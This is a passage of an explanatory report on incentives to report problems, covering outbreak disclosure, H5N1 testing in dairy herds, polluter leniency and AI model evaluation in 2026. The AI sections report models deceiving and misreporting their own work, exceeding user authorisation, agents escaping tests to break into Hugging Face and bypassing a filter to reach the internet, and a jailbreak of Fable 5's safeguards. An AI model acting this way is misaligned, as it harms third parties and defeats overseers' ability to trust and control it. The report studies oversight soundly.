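H − A < d × (H + F)

With no aid and no fine, the farmer can expect to lose less by staying silent unless discovery is certain. If *H* is 100, the aid is 30 and the fine is 50, the farmer reports only if the chance of discovery is above 47%. Raising the aid to 90 lowers that threshold to 7%.

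A farmer can also avoid the choice by never testing, since nobody can be fined for hiding a result they don't have. A duty to report positive results therefore gives people another reason not to test, unless testing is also required. A more sensitive test can make this worse, because it is more likely to come back positive.

### Omicron and the travel bans

Scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of the covid virus quickly. According to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*, they first found it in samples taken in Botswana on 11 November 2021 and in South Africa on 14 November. South Africa notified the World Health Organization on 24 November. By contrast, China reported the 2002 SARS outbreak nearly three months after it began, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

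Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on 25 November, a day before the WHO named the variant. European Union governments agreed on similar restrictions the next day. From 29 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight southern African countries, but not those coming from European countries that were also confirming cases. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants.

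The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples from 19 and 23 November. In 2023, Joseph Tsui and colleagues reconstructed England's Omicron outbreak from more than 115,000 virus genomes. They found that six of the eight largest English lineages were already spreading by 22 November, and that infected travellers kept arriving through countries the ban did not cover. Houriiyah Tegally and colleagues estimated the same year that South Africa was the source of no more than about 2% of Omicron's spread between countries, though the bans may have helped keep that share low.

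A travel ban can still delay an epidemic, but not by much when the virus spreads this fast. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* reports that cases in Botswana doubled every two to three days. At that rate, stopping 90% of infected arrivals delays an epidemic by just over three doublings, or roughly seven to ten days. England was giving booster doses quickly that December, so even a week's delay had some value.

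The cost of the bans is also uncertain. Tourism businesses reported many cancellations when the bans began at the start of South Africa's main holiday season, but the surge in infections would have put off some visitors anyway. The bans also threatened the surveillance that had found the variant. Tulio de Oliveira, a leader of South Africa's sequencing work, warned that his laboratories could run out of chemicals because so few flights were arriving. Britain and the United States lifted their restrictions before the end of the year.

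South African scientists kept reporting anyway, and in early 2022 they identified two more forms of Omicron, BA.4 and BA.5. But they routinely publish genome sequences, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how governments that control what laboratories release would act.

### Do expected barriers delay reports?

A late report looks much the same whether a government hid an outbreak or failed to notice it. In *Concealing Disease*, the political scientist Catherine Worsnop tried to separate these explanations using data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that both weak surveillance and unwillingness to report contribute to delays. Governments have good reason to expect trade or travel restrictions if they report an outbreak. About a quarter of countries imposed them during the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, although the WHO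 thought they offered little extra protection. A government that fears restrictions may also spend less on surveillance, so some apparent inability to detect outbreaks could come from reluctance to report them.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, when the incentives to report changed twice. After a 1987 outbreak linked to the Hajj, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and countries became less likely to report cases. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccine to countries that reported an outbreak, and reporting rose among countries that had previously reported none. Both changes are what one would expect if governments respond to incentives, though the estimates are less certain because meningitis itself comes and goes.

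Reporting lags are shorter in countries where more people use the internet and the press is freer. Officials there may report sooner because the news will get out anyway. But these countries also tend to be richer, so the shorter lags could instead reflect better laboratories.

### What the International Health Regulations do

*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains that since the nineteenth century, governments have sought agreements in which countries report outbreaks promptly and others limit trade restrictions in return. The International Health Regulations are the current version of this bargain. Before 2005, they required countries to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* notes that countries often failed to do so because they feared harm to their trade and tourism, and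 that the WHO could not enforce the rules.

The 2005 revision replaced the list of diseases with a broader duty. A country must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours, and if the event might become an international emergency, it must notify the WHO within the next 24. The WHO can also use unofficial sources, such as news reports, and ask the government to verify them. During the SARS outbreak, phone messages and posts on ProMED-mail, an email service for disease reports, had already prompted the WHO to question China. If the government won't cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. These powers raise *d* in the inequality.

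*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* finds that official reports caught up with ProMED-mail around the time of the revision. However, the gap had already narrowed sharply in 2003, so the SARS scare may partly explain the improvement. The WHO also still depends on governments, because it generally needs a country's consent before it announces that an outbreak there is confirmed, according to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*.

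The regulations do less to protect countries that report. A government that turns travellers away must explain its reasons to the WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but cannot penalise it. The regulations also do not bind airlines. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* finds that the travel industry's own decisions contributed significantly to the loss of travel during the West African Ebola epidemic.

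Amendments in force since September 2025 added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", a committee to help countries apply the rules, and arrangements for finding money. They did not give the WHO power to overrule a travel ban. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, instead offers countries something in return for sharing. Under a planned annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, donating at least half of that. No country can ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want anonymous access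 to the sequences, which would make it hard to hold users to any promise. After a ninth round of talks ended in November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Even a finished annex would not stop other countries from closing their borders to the first country to report an outbreak.

### Why dairy farmers avoided testing

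American officials first identified bird flu in dairy cattle in March 2024. KFF Health News' *How America lost control of bird flu* (2024) reports that the virus kills 2% to 5% of infected cows and cuts a herd's milk production by about 20%. Farmers suffer these losses whether or not they test. A positive result changes little about the treatment, which is mainly fluids and nursing, but it brings a quarantine and the risk that buyers will find out.

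The Minnesota Board of Animal Health's *What dairy farmers need to know about H5N1 testing* (2025) describes what a positive test meant for farms in the state. No livestock or poultry could enter or leave the farm without a permit. The farmer could keep selling milk from healthy cows, and the board disclosed only the farm's county. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) offered up to $28,000 to farms with a confirmed infection and nothing to those that did not test. A separate programme paid for part of the lost milk. By comparison, Felipe Peña-Mosca and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an outbreak in one Ohio herd of about 3,900 cows had cost $737,500.

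Many farmers apparently decided against testing. In NOTUS's *Mistrust Between Farmers and the Government Is Jeopardizing Bird Flu Response*, the head of Idaho's dairy association estimates that the vast majority of cases nationwide go unreported. Farmers worried about their reputations and distrusted officials. KFF Health News' *Emails reveal how health departments struggle to track human cases* (2024) found that when one Colorado county tried to monitor 26 dairies, 9 refused.

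Researchers could check for unreported infections by testing milk sold in shops. Tarbuck, Franks and colleagues (2026), in *Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025*, tested 168 samples from April and early May 2024 and found traces of the virus in 36%. Farmers had reported only 29 infected herds when the sampling began, fewer than one herd in a thousand. The 36% is not the share of infected herds, because each carton mixes milk from many cows and nearly two-thirds of the positives came from Texas and Kansas. But five states with no reported outbreak also had positive milk, so infections were going unreported.

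### Compulsory milk testing

From late April 2024, farmers had to test up to 30 milking cows in each shipment to another state, but they could avoid the rule by keeping their cattle in the state. *A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle* (Rawson, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the rule had little effect. Its model averaged 121 newly reported outbreaks in the first week of December 2024 with the rule and 151 without it, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

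A second federal order, on 6 December 2024, took much of the decision about whether to report away from farmers. Officials now sample milk from storage silos at processing plants, and states run their own programmes to find infected herds. Because farmers cannot easily stop selling milk, sampling it can reveal infections even when they refuse to call a vet.

Tarbuck and colleagues bought another 477 samples around the new year. All the positives came from California, which was also reporting most of the infected herds, and the researchers credit the federal orders for this closer match between samples and reports. They probably give the December order too much credit, because California had already reported 72% of the country's outbreaks when that order took effect, and the virus may also have died down elsewhere. The programme's samples also revealed two further jumps of the virus into cattle,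 which is better evidence in its favour.

The programme also gives states a reason to test. A state becomes "Unaffected" only after repeated negative tests, and since January 2026 milking cows from Unaffected states have been able to cross state lines without testing. *OK People Move Along Nothing to See Here*, by a retired USDA vet in Hogvet51, quotes a report that Texas was still "Affected" in spring 2026 because it had not sampled every silo, although it had detected nothing since the previous May. Texas became Unaffected soon afterwards.

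By October 2026, 41 states had unaffected status for H5N1 in dairy cattle, according to the United States Animal Health Association's *2026 Resolution 23* (2026). Washington State had sampled all 237 of its dairy farms to earn that status, and Ford's *Bird flu spreads to Washington dairy farms* reports more than 7,000 negative tests there over two years. But between 7 October and 5 November, 43 of the state's herds tested positive. Three dairy workers caught the virus and one died, the first human death that the WHO has linked to infected cattle. Ten states were affected by 20 November, according to Hogvet51's *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review* (2026).

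USDA thinks cattle probably carried the virus to Washington from Idaho. Idaho cows that passed the 30-cow test had already infected herds in Texas and Utah in May. Such a small sample can easily miss an early infection. If 3 cows in a shipment of 300 are infected, testing 30 at random misses all of them about 73% of the time, even with a perfect test. USAHA wants farms in affected states to test milk from the whole herd twice instead. USDA estimates a 70% chance of detecting the virus in a farm's bulk tank in the week before any cow looks ill.

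Frequent sampling may have helped Oregon. KLCC's *Oregon agriculture officials confirm state’s first case of bird flu* (2026) reports that the state's weekly milk tests found its first infected herd in November, and ten days later there was still only one. That could be luck, since Washington's outbreak struck an area with about 60 dairies. By contrast, Kirwan's *USDA, Wisconsin Scale Back Avian Flu Testing On Dairy Herds* (2026) reported in May that federal and Wisconsin officials had cut back on testing because the risk seemed lower.

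### Compensation for those who report

The meningitis study is some of the best evidence that aid increases reporting, but the evidence from dairy farms is less encouraging. Rawson and colleagues note that only 510 farms had applied for aid by January 2025, although more than 875 herds had tested positive. Aid was available for much of 2024, yet many infections still went unreported.

USDA has long reimbursed poultry farmers for flocks it orders them to kill. Farmers do report bird flu outbreaks, but the virus kills chickens so quickly that an outbreak would be hard to hide. Compensation can also make farmers less careful. Since December 2024, USDA has required previously infected farms to pass a biosecurity audit before it will pay them again.

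Officials sometimes agree to limit their monitoring in exchange for cooperation. ProPublica's *Bird Flu Is Raging on a Mink Farm* describes a 2025 deal in Utah, where the agriculture department agreed to tell health officials about infected farms if they did not actively monitor the workers. The health department learned which farms were infected but gave up its best chance of finding out whether the virus had spread to people.

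### Leniency for companies that confess

Regulators can also reduce the penalty for people who report their own violations, but too large a reduction weakens deterrence. The plant in the earlier example saved 100 by polluting and faced an expected penalty of 200. If the regulator charges 190 to plants that confess, a plant that has already polluted is better off confessing, and the charge still deters plants from polluting. If the charge is only 20, the plant can pollute, confess and come out 80 ahead. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the general argument in 1994.

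Since the 1980s, the EPA has waived or reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations, and it formalised the terms in 1995. A company must normally fix the problem within 60 days, and repeat violations do not qualify. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, which limits how much the leniency weakens deterrence.

Companies use the policy, but perhaps not for the violations that matter most. In 2004 Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and were often failures to report or keep records. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that plants were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action. Leniency therefore seems to work best where companies already fear being caught.

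In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less. However, the companies chose to report, so some may already have been improving.

### Detection without the reporter's consent

Tests of shop-bought milk, which needed no one's permission, showed that farmers were under-reporting infections, but officials cannot identify the infected farm from a carton. The results can at most help them decide where to require tests. This approach is harder to use for people. *Union warns bird flu cases undercounted in Washington* (Whiteside, 2026) reports a farmworkers' union's claim that dairy workers with symptoms were avoiding tests because they feared missing work or attracting immigration officers.

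Anonymous testing removes most of the harm a positive result can do to the person tested. In September 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took blood from 150 cattle vets without recording their names and gave each a $50 gift card. *Seroprevalence of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5) Virus Infections* reports that three had antibodies suggesting a recent infection. One worked only in states with no known infected cattle. The survey could show that official counts were missing infections, but it came too late to protect anyone the three vets might have infected.

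## Have measurements of AI systems changed what companies and governments do?

AI companies have delayed or restricted several models because of test results. In June 2026, one outside test report led within about a day to the withdrawal of the most capable model that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had released to the public. Most of the clear cases concern a model's hacking ability or its failure to stay within its instructions. Usually the company that built the model also ran the test and decided how to respond. The best-known measurement of AI progress, METR's time horizon, is harder to connect to any particular decision.

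### METR's time horizon

METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the success rate at 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. It will complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. These are the times a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

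METR's January 2026 table listed a horizon of 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

The time horizon passes the different-reading test only if some decision depends on it. OpenAI describes METR's evaluation as a supplement to the tests it runs under its safety policy, so a long horizon does not seem to trigger any safeguard by itself. Laws that single out the most capable models tend to define them by compute instead. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

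If METR had measured a time horizon of four hours for Mythos instead of 16, forecasters would have expected AI to automate research later, and some officials might have worried less. But Anthropic would probably still have restricted the model, because its stated concern was hacking. Like the Keeling curve, the time horizon has informed much debate and may well have made people readier to accept other measures, but nobody has shown which decisions would have gone differently without it.

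### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A capability threshold is easier to connect to decisions, because the company says in advance what it will do if a model crosses that threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended system when given only a goal.

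In early August 2026, GPT-6 Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, but limited its strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

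If Astra had scored lower, OpenAI would very probably have released it with fewer restrictions. OpenAI had set the threshold before testing, and the restrictions made the product worse for some paying customers. But the result changed only the terms of the release, and OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards good enough.

An outside test of the same model had less visible effect. In late September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results from tests on simulated networks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment much more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29% of runs for Astra and 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. AISI has no power to restrict a model, and Astra had already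 been on sale for weeks when the results were published.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Part of the problem was that OpenAI had trained the model to give up less easily on hard tasks, which also makes a model more likely to push past its limits.

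OpenAI would presumably have launched the model as planned if the test results had been better. But outsiders know about these tests mainly from what the company told the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI also made the decision days after an agent in training had escaped its controls, which gave it other reasons to be careful. The decision served both safety and profit, because few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. A threshold is harder to uphold when the company would lose a lot by admitting that a model had crossed it.

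### When crossing the line costs too much

Anthropic first adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, led a rewrite that dropped this implied commitment and took effect in February 2026.

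*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an insider's account of how the earlier thresholds changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Blocking "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, needed help from many teams that had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have done this nearly as well without a public policy that everyone knew the leadership supported. Staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard also had to consider how they would explain it in the next published report.

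The higher thresholds, by contrast, made Karnofsky feel "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's staff understood these thresholds to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought models could well reach the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without pausing development, possibly for years, while competitors carried on. Declaring that a model had reached one of these thresholds would therefore have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public that he could see.

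Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements. He led the rewrite, so he had reason to portray the old policy as harmful, but such an incentive in a company's risk assessments is also awkward for its own adviser to admit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists the same incentive among the justifications for the change.

A very burdensome threshold can thus reverse the different-reading test, so that the decision a company wants to make influences the reading. The polluters in earlier sections faced a similar temptation, but they had to distort an instrument's readings or deceive an auditor, whereas an AI company that assesses its own models only has to settle an uncertain judgement in its own favour. These judgements are often very uncertain. Nine months after Anthropic switched on the stronger protections, and after a large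 randomised trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a long period in which companies can show neither that their models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and in which a company that paused alone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Under its new *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and aims to have the reports reviewed by outsiders. Karnofsky argues that it is easier to report a high risk honestly when no self-imposed penalty follows. That is probably true, but Surat's mills also faced no consequences for their readings before the market began, and measurement alone did little to their emissions. Critics also felt misled. One commenter replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalls that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit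 commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky answers that the policy always had an escape clause, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, two weeks before it released its next models. Such revisions may well be improvements, since the first thresholds were guesses about systems that did not exist yet. But they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model falls below a threshold because the model is safer or because the threshold has changed.

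### Tests, incidents and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Within eight months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. These pauses mostly followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had reached systems they were not supposed to access.

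| When (2026) | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra without stricter controls | An evaluation of Astra |
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | A break-in by its agents, and the evaluation of Astra |
| August | Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations and some riskier training, for several weeks | The discovery that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests |
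| September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training that reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal evaluations |

In July, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations had escaped the test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for concern, so the August pause cannot be attributed to either alone.

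The September pause is easier to explain. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline got round a filter and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted other work with its most capable models until it had added precautions.

Incidents probably persuade managers more than tests do because they are harder to dispute. A company can call a test unrealistic, but not a break-in at another company, which may also bring lawsuits and investigations. Even so, an incident can't change anything without measurement. In September OpenAI's own monitoring caught the agent quickly. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI worked out that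 one of its own tests was the source. During those five days OpenAI had no reason to stop anything, because the attack had not been traced to its test.

The pauses are only partial evidence against Karnofsky's prediction. The companies gave something up by pausing, and no law required them to. But OpenAI's August pause in training lasted only two weeks, and a threshold alone explains only the narrower restriction on internal work with Astra.

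### The test report that shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but had strong safeguards against hacking. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had found a way round those safeguards.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. That afternoon it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

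The report clearly drove the decision. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. It is much less clear that the findings justified the decision. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

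Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company and read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was "way out of line" with its contents. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the test lacked a comparison with what people can already do with older models. Without that comparison, showing that a new model can do something dangerous is weak evidence of how much risk it adds. An official gave another explanation, telling Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, the government was reacting to what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, and a small failure was enough to alarm it.

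The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One factor in the score would be how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. One person told Axios that the United States now had "a de-facto licensing regime".

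### What the law attaches to a bad result

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the Fable shutdown, rules out a licensing regime on paper. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified test of models' hacking ability and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other partners, but they cannot refuse the label. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest".

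The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only months old, so there is little evidence yet of how readily the Commission will use them.

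American states have mostly relied on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish their safety policies, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, the Illinois audits will start with the same weakness that ruined Gujarat's, unless someone rechecks the auditors' work. California's planned registry of AI auditors deals with who may carry out audits. It can help expose dishonest auditors, but it does not by itself oblige developers to hire an auditor or act on the findings.

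Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the checker examines | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Compliance and serious risks of general-purpose models | Restriction or withdrawal of the model, and fines for violations |
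| US executive order | Federal government (the NSA) | Hacking ability | A label, then voluntary early access |
| White House accord | The company | Left largely to the company | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publication |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | OpenAI | Models and safeguards during training and internal use | Publication, or advice to OpenAI's researchers |

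Public money pays for the Commission's and the NSA's work. Other organisations that check AI systems have less settled funding. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that "the problem, as always, is money". METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

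### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company supervises its models, which a test of the model alone cannot show. Apollo is one of the evaluators that companies might host, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

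Anthropic has gone further so far. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted text. This is an improvement on the arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

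Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months in the company examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. OpenAI can ask Apollo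 to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

That last condition matters because employees may know about problems that leave little trace in the data. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Even if OpenAI is right about the firings, such fear could keep an evaluator with full access to a company's computers from learning much from its staff.

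Independence is the other weak point. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on the findings and to have no other significant business with the company. In China, air monitors' readings fell after cities gave the monitoring firms extra contracts, which shows why the second condition is needed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts a similar principle and rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company. Yet one of Anthropic's evaluators belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like a contract to help with research than an assessment, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm.

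None of these evaluators can stop a release. They can publish a bad finding, and customers, investors or regulators may then react. That could threaten a company that markets itself as safe, but it won't be clear whether the reports change any company's decisions until the first ones under the new terms are out.

### Who should run the tests?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. He models it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by its members. Companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The proposal is attractive because the companies have the money, the computing power and most of the experts, and could start without waiting for Congress.

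Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. He wants CAISI to publish a set of standard tests alongside the government's classified ones, and to place its own engineers in the companies. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy systems that lack evidence from these tests, so a company could lose federal sales over a bad result without the need for a new regulator. But he concedes that the team he assembled in 2023 had neither the funding nor the access to do this. A government can also neglect or misuse its own tests, and the Fable episode suggests that officials may act before anyone has checked a result.

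Publishing the tests also has a drawback. A developer can train a model on the published questions, much as carmakers tuned their engines to a published driving pattern. Taylor replies that the algorithms that protect government data are public and still secure. The comparison is not very convincing, because a good cipher stays hard to break after everyone has studied it, while a test can become easier to pass once its questions are known. CAISI could avoid some of this problem by publishing its methods and keeping the questions secret.

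The law professor Gillian Hadfield prefers private verifiers licensed by the government. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), she argues that CAISI can't just run the tests itself because good enough tests don't exist yet, and that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to invent them. She supports the Great American AI Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat in the House of Representatives. The bill would require verification of the most powerful models, and CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk. Verifiers would report at least twice a year, and if one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Hadfield helped develop this approach, so she is not a neutral judge of it.

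The bill would fix the largest gap in the voluntary schemes by allowing a bad result to stop a release. But competition among verifiers could weaken it. If developers can pick any licensed firm, the most lenient one may win the most business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. Developers could instead pay into a central fund from which CAISI hires and assigns the verifiers, so that no verifier would lose work by reporting a dangerous model.

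## What can outsiders verify about AI development?

Even an independent verifier can reach the wrong conclusion if a company discloses only part of its work. Outsiders can already check fairly reliably how many AI chips a known data centre holds. Nobody has yet shown that outsiders can check what all those chips computed, at least when the operator has something to hide, and the most convincing published tests so far cover a single chip.

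### Five kinds of claim

A developer or government might have to prove how many chips it has, how much compute a training run used, what model it trained, how that model behaves, or how people use it. Of these, only the chips leave strong physical evidence.

| What a checker wants to know | Physical trace | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist, and where | Strong: the chips, their buildings, power lines and cooling | Sales records, to find sites that nobody declared |
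| How much compute a training run used | Weak: electricity use shows activity but not its purpose | A record of what each chip did |
| What the developer trained | Almost none | The training data, the code and the finished model |
| How the model behaves | None | Access to the model, and good tests |
| How the model is deployed | Weak: network traffic, and whatever the public can see | Proof of which model is running |

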